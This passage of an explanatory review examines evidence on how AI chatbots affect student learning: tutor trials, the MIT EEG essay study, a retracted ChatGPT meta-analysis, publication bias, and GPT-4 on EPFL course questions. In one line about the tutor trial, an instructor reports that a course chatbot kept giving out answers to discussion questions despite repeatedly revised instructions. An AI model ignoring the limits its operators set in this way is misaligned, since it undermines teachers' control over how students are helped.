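| AI tool | A tutor integrated into courses | Each instructor's own design |
| Measure of performance | Final grades | Supervised exams |
| Effect on performance | −0.37 SD | +0.26 to +0.32 SD |
| Effect on participation | −0.90 SD | −0.07 SD, not significant |

The loss of 0.37 SD comes from comparing sections of the same course. Across all courses, the loss was 0.29 SD and was not statistically significant. It appeared larger for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

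The findings may conflict partly because of what was measured. Final grades often include homework and participation, so if students with the tutor participated less, their grades could have fallen more than their knowledge did. Some may have visited the course website less because the tutor answered their questions. Even so, a fall of 0.90 SD is very large, and the simplest explanation is that many students used the tutor in place of other work.

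Li and colleagues have the better measure of learning. They randomly assigned classes to start using the tools at once or a term later, and compared each class with the same instructor's earlier classes:

effect = change in classes with the tools − change in classes still waiting

Their exam results cover 4,768 students in 44 classes. The margin of error is about 0.25 SD, so the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to half an SD. The margin would have been about 0.06 SD if they had assigned students individually, but students in the same class share a teacher and an exam, and one unusually hard exam affects them all. The lower estimate, 0.26 SD, is probably safer because it uses averages for whole classes, while the higher one leaves out students in the AI classes who didn't consent to share their data.

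The researchers also dropped ten classes whose exams didn't reliably prevent AI use. They hadn't planned to, but if they had kept those classes, the exam scores would have reflected cheating as well as learning.

Li and colleagues credit the gain to instructors' knowledge of their own students, in contrast to centrally designed tools like the tutor that Liu and colleagues tested. That is plausible, but no class in their trial received a centrally designed tool, so their study has the same problem as Kestin's. The instructors had volunteered, and those who built tools may also have put more thought into the rest of their teaching. The tools ranged from practice questions and Socratic coaching to simulations and help with finding course materials. The chatbots also did not always stay within their limits. One instructor rewrote the instructions several times, but the chatbot "kept giving out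 details and answering discussion questions".

The trial was too small to show which designs worked. Cutting the margin of error from 0.25 to 0.1 standard deviations would take roughly six times as many classes. Giving different designs to students in the same class would require far fewer people, but Li and colleagues ruled that out, partly on the ethical ground that everyone in a class should have the same help.

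## An essay-writing study at MIT and other reports of weaker learning

The best-known claim that AI weakens learning is about ordinary ChatGPT, not course tutors, and rests largely on recordings of brain activity. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) at the MIT Media Lab compared people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. They reported that ChatGPT users had the weakest connectivity between brain regions and struggled to quote their own essays. The study hardly tested what participants knew, though, and experiments that did test knowledge have had mixed results.

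### Essays with ChatGPT, Google or no tools

The team recruited 60 people aged 18 to 39 from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* Fifty-four completed three sessions, 18 in each of three groups. The first could use only ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, the second had Google without its AI answers, and the third had no internet access. In each session, participants had 20 minutes to answer an SAT essay question, such as whether people should always think before they speak. They wore electrode caps while writing, and the researchers interviewed them about their essays.

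ChatGPT users felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them accurately. Quoting accuracy is the study's closest measure of memory, but it partly depends on whether participants wrote the sentences themselves, because someone who pastes in a sentence has had little opportunity to memorise it. The search group, who had to put what they found into their own words, quoted about as well as the group without tools.

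In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) see the search group's result as evidence against the idea that handing more work to a tool creates more "cognitive debt", the MIT team's term for the harm of relying on AI. The result is evidence against a debt that grows with any kind of outside help, but there could still be a harm specific to having the text written for you.

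Stanković and colleagues also argue that repeating one sentence is a poor test of learning, since understanding matters more. ChatGPT's sentences may be more complex and so harder to remember. The MIT researchers asked participants about the arguments in their essays, which would have been a better test, but reported no results from that question.

### What the recordings measure

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltage changes at the scalp. Each electrode registers the combined activity of a very large number of brain cells, and software separates the signal into frequency bands, such as theta (roughly 4 to 8 cycles a second), alpha (8 to 13) and beta (13 to 30). For each pair of electrodes, the software then estimates the strength and direction of the statistical relationship between their signals, which the study calls "connectivity". This shows how closely the activity in two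 places is coordinated, but not what the person is thinking or will remember.

Kosmyna told Scientific American that more connectivity isn't necessarily good or bad, because it can mean that someone is deeply engaged, thinking inefficiently or overwhelmed. Stanković and colleagues add that lower connectivity may reflect shifts in attention, a change of strategy or weaker motivation.

The groups were also doing different tasks. Composing an essay from memory in 20 minutes requires planning, recalling examples and choosing words, while a ChatGPT user mostly writes requests and reads the replies, so the recordings were likely to differ. In *ChatGPT and “cognitive debt”*, Kovanovic and Marrone (2025) compare this to doing sums with and without a calculator, where people working by hand would "sweat" and calculator users would hardly notice the effort.

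To connect the recordings to learning, researchers would have to show that people with lower connectivity later knew less. An essay about whether to think before speaking is a poor choice for this test because there is no set body of facts to learn. The blockchain and gene-editing topics at Middlebury would have worked better.

### Criticisms of the sample and the analysis

Stanković and colleagues calculated that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. For three groups with evenly spaced averages, a medium-sized difference is a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the highest and the lowest. A 95% chance is a demanding standard, and the more usual 80% would require about 100 participants by the same formula. The MIT study's 54 participants gave it roughly an even chance. Some of its analyses of single essay topics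 used only two to four essays per group.

Another problem is that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes. If ChatGPT made no difference to any of the connections, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold of 0.05 would still produce about 50 significant results. They wrote that they had corrected for this "when multiple comparisons were involved", but did not say how strict the correction was or how they had chosen the 1,000 tests.

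Counting significant connections can also mislead. This study counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the count shows how many connections differed but not by how much, which effect sizes would have shown. A group with 100 slightly weaker connections would look much worse than one with 10 far weaker connections.

The results were less uniform than the summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues interpret them as showing that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands, and more significant connections in the beta band than the group without tools. The overall ranking may well be right, since writing unaided would not be expected to take less mental work, but the claims about particular bands and regions need a larger study.

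Evangelista (2026) argues in *Débito cognitivo ou déficit metodológico?* ("Cognitive debt or methodological deficit?") that the study's conclusions about engagement and memory result from a flawed conception of knowledge as well as from technical weaknesses.

### The session in which the groups switched

The claim of a lasting debt depends on a fourth session, which only 18 people completed. Nine former ChatGPT users wrote without tools, and nine people who had written without tools switched to ChatGPT. Everyone wrote again on a topic from an earlier session. The former ChatGPT users' connectivity rose, but not to the level of people who had worked unaided from the start.

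Kovanovic and Marrone think practice explains this. The group without tools had already written three unaided essays and was used to the task, while the former ChatGPT users were writing their first. A fairer comparison is between each group's first unaided essay. There, according to Kovanovic and Marrone, the former ChatGPT users showed slightly more engagement, the opposite of what a debt would produce. This comparison is also imperfect, because the former ChatGPT users had written on the topic before. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that returning to an old topic may draw on different mental resources from starting a new one.

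Connectivity went up when people who had written unaided began using ChatGPT, which also doesn't fit a simple account of harm. Kosmyna suggests that students might benefit more from a chatbot after they have worked on a topic themselves. That is a reasonable idea to test, but with nine people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between the groups is about one standard deviation either way.

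Stanković and colleagues found that the MIT paper contradicts itself on recall in this session. In the results, the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had switched to ChatGPT, but in the discussion they quoted them less accurately. To separate the effects of practice from those of cognitive debt, Stanković and colleagues suggest adding groups who keep the same tool and return to a familiar topic.

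The MIT researchers' *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (Kosmyna and Hauptmann, 2025) predates Stanković and colleagues' comment and does not address the statistics. In the FAQ, Kosmyna and Hauptmann ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" and "harm", and say that peer review has begun. On the project's website, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), the team asks readers to treat the conclusions as preliminary.

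The paper's abstract is worded less carefully. It states that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels" over four months. Describing lower connectivity as underperformance assumes that more connectivity is better, which Kosmyna has said isn't necessarily true.

### Cognitive offloading

The study would matter more if the recordings captured a process known to weaken learning. The usual candidate is cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a shopping list, a calculator or a chatbot. The hypothesis is that doing some of this work builds memory, so a person who hands it over gets the result without the learning.

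Delikoura and colleagues explain it through cognitive load theory, which divides the mental effort of studying into three parts. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the material, extraneous load comes from the way it is presented, and germane load is the effort of connecting new knowledge to what the student already knows. A chatbot that rewrites a badly organised chapter reduces extraneous load, which ought to help. But if the explanation is so easy to follow that the student never stops to think, germane load falls too. The student may also lose the moments of confusion that would have prompted them to check their understanding.

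The hypothesis predicts that people will do worse without the tool on the particular work they handed over, though their work with it may look as good as before or better. Handing over a chore that has little to do with the subject, such as formatting a bibliography, should do no harm and may leave more time for study.

The results for the Turkish pupils fit this prediction, since the standard chatbot raised their practice scores but lowered their later test scores. The gain at Middlebury also fits, though more loosely, because more students there used ChatGPT as a tutor than as a writer. Contractor and Reyes found that 56% of the students with access had it explain concepts, while 29% had it draft responses.

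The hypothesis can explain almost any result after the fact. Researchers can attribute worse learning to students handing the chatbot the wrong effort, and better learning to their handing over only useless effort. To test the hypothesis properly, they have to specify beforehand which effort matters, assign some people to hand it over to a chatbot, and then examine them on it.

### Experiments that tested knowledge

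A writing experiment with university students comes fairly close to such a test. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, describe how Y. Fan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 117 students to different kinds of support. Essay scores improved more with ChatGPT, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much knowledge they gained or how well they applied it to something new. The better essays are therefore not evidence that students learned more, or that they learned less. With 117 students in all, the margin of error for comparing any two equal groups is at least 0.36 SD, so the study could have missed a moderate loss or a gain like the one at Middlebury.

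*How AI impacts skill formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a clearer loss, though among software developers rather than enrolled students. The developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later unaided test, according to Contractor and Reyes.

This result may differ from Middlebury's because a developer can get working code from a chatbot without understanding the library, whereas an explanation of gene editing contains the facts that the Middlebury test covered. But the participants, tests and tasks all differed, so we can't tell from the two results which difference mattered. The finding is most relevant to programming courses, where students also learn libraries by using them.

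Other workplace studies summarised by Contractor and Reyes have more encouraging results. Cruces and colleagues (2026) found that adults with less education kept some of their gains from AI on a later task without it. Autor and colleagues (2026) found that after patent lawyers used an AI drafting assistant, senior lawyers' unaided work improved but junior lawyers' did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could see why a draft was good and borrow from it, while the juniors could only accept it. Most students are more like the junior lawyers, which is a reason not to expect the senior lawyers' result in a first-year course.

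The offloading hypothesis is about lasting memory, so a test a month or more after studying would be more informative than one on the same day. In universities, the nearest experimental evidence comes from exams in courses that used AI for a term. Supervised exam scores rose in the trial at 19 universities described above, and exam scores didn't change in the semester-long experiment at Amherst. Neither result fits a large, general loss of learning. But in both cases teachers had shaped how students used AI, so the results are weak evidence about students who have ordinary ChatGPT draft every essay for a term. Students also take end-of-course exams soon after revising, when they have relearned much of what they had forgotten.

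Records from real study cover a much longer period. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a tool for reflecting on one's own offloading, cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with an adaptive tutor over ten years as evidence of a "durable cost" to later retention. This appears to be the ALEKS analysis described earlier, whose records don't identify who used AI and so can't support the word "durable". The fall in correct answers on supervised tests is still harder to dismiss than a brain recording, because the tests measured what students could do on their own.

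A convincing trial would randomly assign students to draft with a chatbot, use it only for explanations, or work without it, then test them all unaided a month after the course ended. It would also need to stop students from studying for that test, or at least record whether they did.

### Students' own reports of dependence

Many claims about overreliance come from students' self-reports. *PAUSE* cites a 2024 finding that students who used ChatGPT heavily reported growing difficulty retaining knowledge. Fan and Liu surveyed students across China in the summer of 2026, analysed 313 questionnaires and interviewed 18 respondents. Some interviewees said they depended on AI or skipped the reasoning in their work. Others said they had learned to write more specific requests, to check some answers more carefully than others, and to choose which parts of the work to hand over to AI.

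Such reports deserve attention because students know things about their habits that tests don't measure, but the reports are weak evidence of lost knowledge. Struggling students may turn to ChatGPT more, and students who have read about "cognitive debt" may blame the chatbot for ordinary forgetting. Students can also misjudge AI's effect in its favour. At Middlebury, those who had worked without AI overestimated its benefit to their later scores more than sixfold.

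Fan and Liu's respondents reported academic gains more often for assignments than for exams. This difference is consistent with offloading, but it would also appear if AI had no effect on learning, because students can usually use a chatbot on an assignment but not in an exam.

In a survey of 443 Chinese students by Ma and colleagues (2026), summarised by Fan and Liu, using AI was linked to greater confidence in one's own abilities, which in turn was linked to better academic performance. Using AI was also linked to handing more thinking over to it, which was linked to worse performance. Both effects could be real and partly cancel out, but the survey can't establish this, because students who were already doing badly may have handed over more of their thinking for that reason.

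*PAUSE* also uses the term "AI-Chatbot-Induced Cognitive Atrophy" for a gradual weakening of judgement in people who habitually accept a chatbot's answers. "Atrophy" implies that people lose an ability they once had. The experiments with negative results found instead that people who used AI, such as the Turkish pupils with the standard chatbot, learned less than people who didn't. To demonstrate atrophy, researchers would have to measure the same people's judgement before and after a long period of use and compare the change with that of similar people who had used AI less.

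Critical thinking is also hard to measure by observing students. Luo and Yin (2026), again as described by Fan and Liu, read the real chatbot conversations of 11 students over a semester of assessed work. Only 12% of the conversations showed the students taking charge, for example by challenging an answer or directing the chatbot according to what the assignment required. This is direct evidence of behaviour, but it comes from very few students. They may also have questioned answers in the other 88% without telling the chatbot, for example by checking them in a textbook.

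Researchers could measure overreliance better by giving students a mixture of correct and incorrect chatbot answers and recording which ones they accept. A student who accepts 95% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones is using the chatbot sensibly, while one who accepts 95% of both is relying on it blindly. The two would look much the same in a course where the chatbot was nearly always right.

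### Whether guidance changes how students use AI

Researchers at the University of Southern California surveyed 1,000 American college students and found that most used AI for "executive help", a quick solution with little effort. The alternative is "instrumental help", using AI to clarify a concept or build a skill. Students whose professors encouraged them to use AI thoughtfully were significantly more likely to use it in ways that support learning, according to *AI is changing how students learn* (McQuiston, 2025).

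The survey does not show that the encouragement caused the difference. Professors who discuss AI with their students may also set assignments that are harder to hand over to it, and keen students may be more likely to notice and remember such advice. The finding that most students want quick answers seems to conflict with the conversations at Middlebury, where students used AI most often for explanations. However, those students were in a supervised room and knew that a test was coming.

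The Chilean trial is better evidence. Randomly chosen students scored higher after receiving advice by email, though some of that gain may have come from using the assistant more. To find out whether they also used it differently, researchers could count in each group's conversations how often students asked for a solution and how often they asked for a reason.

The USC team also tested ABE, a writing tool that takes students through steps such as clarifying a claim and considering counterarguments. Students reported that they used it to improve their writing and did not rely on it for complete drafts. These self-reports do not measure what the students learned.

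If a student can get full marks for an essay that ChatGPT wrote, following a professor's advice to use it thoughtfully means extra work for no extra credit. Kovanovic and Marrone argue that teachers should change the task, as schools did in the 1970s when they responded to calculators by making exams harder. In their example, a trainee teacher uses AI to produce a detailed lesson plan and then has to defend it in an oral examination. The trainee can still let AI write the plan, but has to understand it well enough to answer an examiner's questions.

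## A retracted meta-analysis and the average effect on learning

Experiments on AI and learning have found gains, losses and no difference. Meta-analyses average the results of such experiments. The best-known one on ChatGPT reported a very large benefit in May 2025, but its publisher retracted it less than a year later. Some of the remaining meta-analyses report average effects six times as large as others.

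### The paper and its retraction

Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University in China published *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* in Humanities & Social Sciences Communications, a Springer Nature journal. They pooled 51 studies from November 2022 to February 2025 that were meant to compare students who used ChatGPT with students who didn't. They reported effects of 0.867 standard deviations on learning performance, 0.456 on learning perception and 0.457 on higher-order thinking.

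An effect of 0.867 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 81st percentile. Contractor and Reyes cite an average gain of 0.29 SD from structured tutoring by people, so ChatGPT's effect, taken at face value, was about three times as large.

Wang and Fan suggested that governments promote ChatGPT in universities and secondary schools, according to GovTech's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Ben Williamson, who studies digital education at the University of Edinburgh, told 404 Media (*'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*, 2026) that readers had opened their paper almost 400,000 times within a month. It eventually received more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*.

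Springer Nature retracted Wang and Fan's meta-analysis on 22 April 2026. In the notice, the editor cited "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined confidence in the analysis and its conclusions, and said the authors had not responded to correspondence about the retraction. The notice doesn't list the discrepancies, but critics have made more specific charges about both the calculations and the studies pooled.

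### How a meta-analysis produces an average

Many meta-analyses express each study's result as Hedges' *g*, which is the effect in standard deviations with a small correction:

*g* = (1 − 3 ÷ (4*N* − 9)) × (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ pooled SD

*N* is the total number of students, and the pooled SD combines the spread of scores within each group. Suppose 25 students who used ChatGPT average 78 on a test, 25 who didn't average 72, and the SD is 12. The uncorrected effect, Cohen's *d*, is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.50. Small samples exaggerate *d* slightly on average, so it is multiplied by a correction factor, here 1 − 3 ÷ 191, or 0.984, which gives a *g* of about 0.49. The correction makes little difference with 50 students but would lower the result by nearly 10% with ten.

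The correction doesn't make a small study precise. With 25 students in each group, the margin of error is about 0.56 either way, so a *g* of 0.49 is compatible with no effect and also with one twice as large. A meta-analysis therefore gives more weight to studies with less random error:

weight = 1 ÷ (variance due to chance + variance between studies)

The variance due to chance shrinks as a study gets larger. The variance between studies measures how much the true effects differ. They will differ if, for example, one class used ChatGPT as a tutor for a term and another used it to write one essay. Suppose a second study has 800 students and a *g* of 0.10. If the true effect is the same in every study, the variance between studies is zero, so the large study counts about 16 times as much as the small one and the weighted average is 0.12.

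If true effects differ widely, the variance between studies is much larger than each study's sampling variance. One of the meta-analyses discussed below reports a between-study variance of 2.98. At that value, the two studies count almost equally and their average is about 0.29. When results are this scattered, dozens of tiny studies can outweigh a few large ones.

### Errors in the calculation

Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic of the Arctic University of Norway examined the paper within months of its publication. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)*, they report numerous errors in data extraction, the step in which researchers copy averages, SDs and group sizes from the original papers. In the example above, copying the standard error of each average (2.4) instead of the SD (12) would inflate the effect from 0.5 to 2.5.

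Ingebrigtsen and Lukic also found conflicting counts of the included studies and improper weighting, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026). They argued that the paper's own forest plot, a chart showing the effect in each study, pointed to an average closer to 0.5 than to 0.867. When two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan resolved nothing, they urged the editors to consider retraction. Plagiarism Today reports that Springer Nature confirmed their work was largely responsible for the retraction, so the editor was probably referring to these discrepancies.

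Similar mistakes appear in papers that have not been retracted. Valencia-Arias, Salazar Montoya and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative artificial intelligence transform university learning?*, pooled nine correlations and reported an average of 0.76, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.07, even though a correlation can't exceed 1. They apparently reported values on a transformed scale without converting them back, since the paper elsewhere gives the average as 0.64.

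A correct conversion would not make the result valid, because the nine correlations measure different things and at least two are not about learning. One relates students' gender to their use of chatbots, and the other relates anxiety about AI to acceptance of it.

Patrick O'Neill examined a sample of meta-analyses on AI in education and concluded that none provided a valid basis for its claims. Williamson describes the audit in *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* (Code Acts in Education).

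### The quality of the pooled studies

Ilkka Tuomi, a Finnish researcher, wrote on LinkedIn soon after publication that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies, and that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students using ChatGPT. He later wrote that some of the studies came from low-quality and potentially predatory journals. Predatory journals charge authors fees and do little to check their papers.

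Williamson doubts that dozens of good studies could have been run, reviewed and published within two and a half years of ChatGPT's release. The timing is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove the studies were poor. The Turkish and Harvard experiments described above both ran in autumn 2023, so good work was possible, but it is hard to believe there was much of it.

*Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) checked the individual studies in Wang and Fan's paper and in an earlier meta-analysis by Deng and colleagues, which had reported an effect of 0.70. The two shared 31 studies, so their agreement only weakly confirms either result. Of the 20 studies that only Wang and Fan used, four should not have been included. One was a duplicate, one had been retracted, one did not compare a ChatGPT group with a control group, and one was itself a meta-analysis.

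For the remaining studies, two people independently checked whether the ChatGPT group and the comparison group had the same teaching methods, practice for the test and study time. In many studies, the groups differed on at least one of these or there was too little information to tell. Lawson and colleagues give the example of students who can look things up with ChatGPT while solving problems, compared with students who have no help. If the first group does better, a search engine or a textbook might have produced the same gain.

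How much this matters depends on the question. A lecturer with 300 students and no time to comment on drafts may reasonably want to know whether chatbot feedback is better than none, even if a person's feedback would work equally well. But if the ChatGPT group also studied for longer, the lecturer can't tell how much of any difference in results came from the chatbot.

### High scores without learning

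Lawson and colleagues found that in some of the studies, students in certain ChatGPT groups could still use ChatGPT during the final test. This can produce a large measured learning effect even when those students have learned no more than the comparison group.

Suppose two groups have the same knowledge and would both average 60% on an unaided test, with an SD of 10 points. One group takes the test with ChatGPT, which corrects a quarter of the answers they would have got wrong. Their average rises to 70%, an effect of 1 SD. If they took the test again without ChatGPT, the effect would be zero.

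Something close to this happened in an experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues, which Contractor and Reyes summarise. The researchers taught programming to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom had an AI code generator. Those learners did 1.67 SD better while they had the tool. On an unaided test straight afterwards, the difference was −0.05 SD. (A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at modifying code, a result on the edge of statistical significance.)

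A careless meta-analysis that gave 1.67 and −0.05 equal weight would report an average of 0.81. That is close to Wang and Fan's figure, even though the only unaided test of the two, with the result of −0.05, showed no gain.

Wang and Fan called their outcome "learning performance", which could include work students did while using ChatGPT. Lawson and colleagues reply that the paper recommended ChatGPT "to support student learning", and that this recommendation requires evidence of what students can do afterwards.

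### Results that nobody published

A meta-analysis can only include results that reviewers can find. Researchers are less likely to write up disappointing results, and journals are less likely to accept them. This publication bias makes the published average too high.

In an extreme case, publication bias can make an ineffective tool appear to improve learning substantially. Suppose ChatGPT has no effect, and many teams test it with 25 students in each group. By chance, about one team in 40 will find a statistically significant benefit. If journals publish only those results, the published average will be about 0.66 SD. With 200 students in each group, it would be about 0.23 SD, because a smaller difference is enough for significance in a larger study.

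One sign of publication bias is that small studies report larger effects than big ones. Hu, Pang and Xing, in *Evaluating the effects of Generative AI on student learning outcomes*, found an average effect of 1.22 in small samples, 0.48 in medium ones and 0.55 in large ones. Teachers might also run small classes more carefully, so the pattern doesn't prove publication bias. The choice of test also seems to matter. The average effect was 0.98 on tests researchers wrote themselves and 0.56 on standardised tests, perhaps because researchers' own tests are closer to what the AI group practised.

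*Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* reports a re-analysis of Wang and Fan's paper that tried to estimate what the average effect would be without publication bias. After the adjustment, the effects shrank greatly and the evidence of a benefit disappeared. This doesn't show that ChatGPT has no benefit, because an average can be too uncertain to support either conclusion.

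František Bartoš and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole field in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*. They collected 1,840 effects from 67 meta-analyses, covering AI in general as well as language models. After adjustment for publication bias, the average effect was 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.323. This estimate is rough because such adjustments depend on assumptions about which results are missing, but it is more believable than the unadjusted average given the strong evidence of publication bias.

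### Four other averages

Published averages differ across three other meta-analyses. *The impact of GenAI on learning outcomes* (Han, Peng and Liu, 2025) pooled 337 results from 68 experiments and quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment of students). *Transforming Learning or Empty Promise?* (Tang, Wang and colleagues) took one result from each of 52 studies.

The largest is by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*. They sorted results from 133 studies by three aims of education: qualification (knowledge and skills), socialisation (taking part in a community) and subjectification (becoming an independent person). The average effects were 0.75, 0.75 and 0.65 respectively. Only the first is mainly about learning in the sense used here, because the other two rest on measures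 such as willingness to communicate, motivation and confidence.

The table compares these with the average that Contractor and Reyes calculated from 14 experiments other than their own.

| | Students | Outcomes | Comparison | Average effect in SD (95% interval) | Unaided tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | School and university | Learning outcomes of various kinds | Traditional instruction | 0.45 (0.43 to 0.47) | Abstract doesn't specify |
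| Tang and colleagues | 34 of 52 studies in higher education | Test scores, grades and other achievement | Traditional instruction without generative AI | 1.19 (0.72 to 1.67) | Not required |
| Huang and colleagues, knowledge and skills | 81% of all studies in higher education | Test scores, critical thinking, creativity | Groups without language models | 0.75 (0.64 to 0.87) | Not required |
| Contractor and Reyes | School and university | Mainly knowledge and skill tests | Mostly usual materials or teaching | 0.19 (0.08 to 0.29) | Yes |

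The meta-analysis built around unaided tests has the smallest average effect, 0.19 SD, as one would expect if some of the others count help from the chatbot as learning. Its 14 studies include both university students and school pupils. In one, 187 dental students in Wuhan trained for a week with instructional videos, with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group later scored 0.67 SD higher on an unaided skills test. Another covered 48 school mathematics classes in Sierra Leone, where lessons with Google's Gemini raised scores by 0.26 SD. The average is therefore not specific to universities, and publication bias would be hard to detect with so few studies.

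The estimate from Tang and colleagues is the least reliable of the four. Their prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new setting would probably fall, runs from −2.27 to 4.64. If the true effects follow a bell curve, generative AI would lower achievement in about a quarter of settings, even though the average effect is 1.19. Their check for publication bias also casts doubt on that average. When they extrapolated from small studies to a hypothetical study with no random error, the effect was −0.34, with an interval from −1.09 to 0.41.

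Some of their figures are also inconsistent with each other. The average effect was 1.33 for science and technology subjects and 1.31 for all other subjects, but 1.19 for all subjects combined. Since the studies all have nearly equal weight, the combined average should be about 1.32, so at least one of the three figures is almost certainly wrong.

Han and colleagues' average, by contrast, looks too precise. They attribute 95% of the variation in their results to real differences between studies, yet their margin of error is only 0.02. A margin that small would be consistent with a calculation that ignored those differences, with about a hundred students per result. Allowing for them would widen the margin to at least 0.1. Ignoring them would also have given large studies much more weight, which may partly explain why the average is well below Tang and colleagues'.

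Huang and colleagues adapted their selection rules partly from Wang and Fan, whose paper had not yet been retracted. They also found signs of publication bias in the results for knowledge and skills, but argued that these did not threaten their conclusions, partly because it would take 4,583 unpublished studies with no effect to make the average statistically insignificant. Even if this means the effect is above zero, it does not show that the effect is anywhere near 0.75, the number a reader is likely to remember.

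East China Normal University's page for the review by Han and colleagues has no correction or retraction notice, and neither do the preprints by Tang and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. A poster abstract from an April 2026 conference, *Generative AI in Education*, looks like another version of the analysis by Tang and colleagues, with 53 studies and an average effect of 1.186. The average effect from Contractor and Reyes comes from a working paper that they have revised several times.

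About 0.2 SD is the most credible of these averages for what students can do unaided. Bartoš and colleagues' adjusted figure is almost the same, but partly by coincidence, because they started from a much broader set of studies and outcomes. A gain of 0.2 SD would move a student from the middle of the class to the 58th percentile. That is a worthwhile gain, and twice the median effect of 0.10 SD that Contractor and Reyes cite for 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

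### When the average applies

The average effect of 0.2 SD is a poor predictor of the effect in any particular course. Bartoš and colleagues put the prediction interval for a new study between −1.5 and 1.9 SD, which includes both severe harm and enormous benefit. Part of that spread must come from weak studies and differences between tests, but the experiments with course tutors suggest that some of the variation in effects is real.

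Meta-analyses often try to explain such differences by comparing groups of studies, but their results conflict. For example, a department could find support in them for a pilot of almost any length. Wang and Fan recommended using ChatGPT for four to eight weeks, while Han and colleagues found stronger effects in short interventions. Huang and colleagues found the largest gains in knowledge and skills after more than eight weeks (1.02 SD) and the smallest at one to four weeks (0.39 SD). Tang and colleagues found no significant difference by length.

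Teacher support is a more plausible explanation. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (2025) reports an average gain of 1.43 SD where teachers supported students' work with the AI and 0.08 SD where they didn't. But the review covers only 19 studies, and teacher support wasn't randomly assigned, so courses with more of it may also have had better teaching or easier tests. The Chilean trial, which assigned advice at random, found a gain of 0.22 SD, so guidance probably helps, but by much less than the 1.35 SD difference in the review.

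An average effect is easier to interpret when the pooled studies are similar. Strohmaier, Bödefeld and Reinhold (2026) cover only mathematics learning and found an average effect of 0.31 SD across 15 studies. They plan to add new studies and publish updates at regular intervals.

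## Course questions at EPFL and the reliability of answers

In 2023, the Swiss university EPFL tested GPT-4 on questions from 50 of its own courses, and the model scored about 66%. Newer models can handle much harder questions, but they still invent references, make errors that students miss, and often mark essays differently from lecturers.

### GPT-4 on EPFL's own courses

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 and the free GPT-3.5 on 5,579 questions in English and French from past exams, assignments and exercise sessions in science and engineering. About 62% were multiple-choice and the rest needed a written answer. The researchers put each question to both models in eight ways, from simply asking it to having the model criticise and revise its first answer.

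The researchers graded the multiple-choice answers against the key. For written answers, GPT-4 itself compared each one with the official solution and rated it correct (1 point), mostly correct (0.66), mostly incorrect (0.33) or incorrect (0). The researchers then took the most common result of the eight attempts at each question. On this measure, GPT-4 averaged 65.8% and GPT-3.5 averaged 52.2%. These averages include partial credit, so they are not the percentages of answers that were fully correct.

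GPT-4 graded its own answers, which is an obvious weakness, so 28 members of the teaching staff also graded 3,732 of them. Their average was within three percentage points of GPT-4's, but in one course the two differed by 26 points, so the overall score is more dependable than the score for any one course. GPT-4 also rated 74% of the answers that the teachers called incorrect as "mostly incorrect", which gave those answers a third of the credit.

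Borges and colleagues also report that GPT-4 answered 85.1% of questions correctly in at least one of its eight attempts. A student could reach that score only by recognising the correct answer whenever GPT-4 gave one. The measure is also very generous for multiple-choice questions, since eight random guesses at a question with four options include the correct answer 90% of the time.

With a pass mark of 50%, GPT-4 would have passed the multiple-choice questions in 89% of courses and the written ones in 77%. These figures leave out projects and laboratory work, which count towards the grade in many EPFL courses. They also leave out questions with diagrams or graphs, on which GPT-4 would probably have done worse.

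### What newer models can do

*Assessing the Capability of LLMs in Solving POSCOMP Questions* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 95 to 100% in mathematics on POSCOMP, a Brazilian entrance exam for postgraduate computing. Students who sat the 2022 exam answered, on average, fewer than nine of the 20 mathematics questions correctly. In *Are LLMs Good For Quantum Software, Architecture, and System Design?* (2026), six models' scores on a quantum computing exam ranged from 28 for a fast version of Gemini 3 to 71 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. With extra help, a GPT model scored 83, well above the students. A student's results can therefore depend heavily on which model they use.

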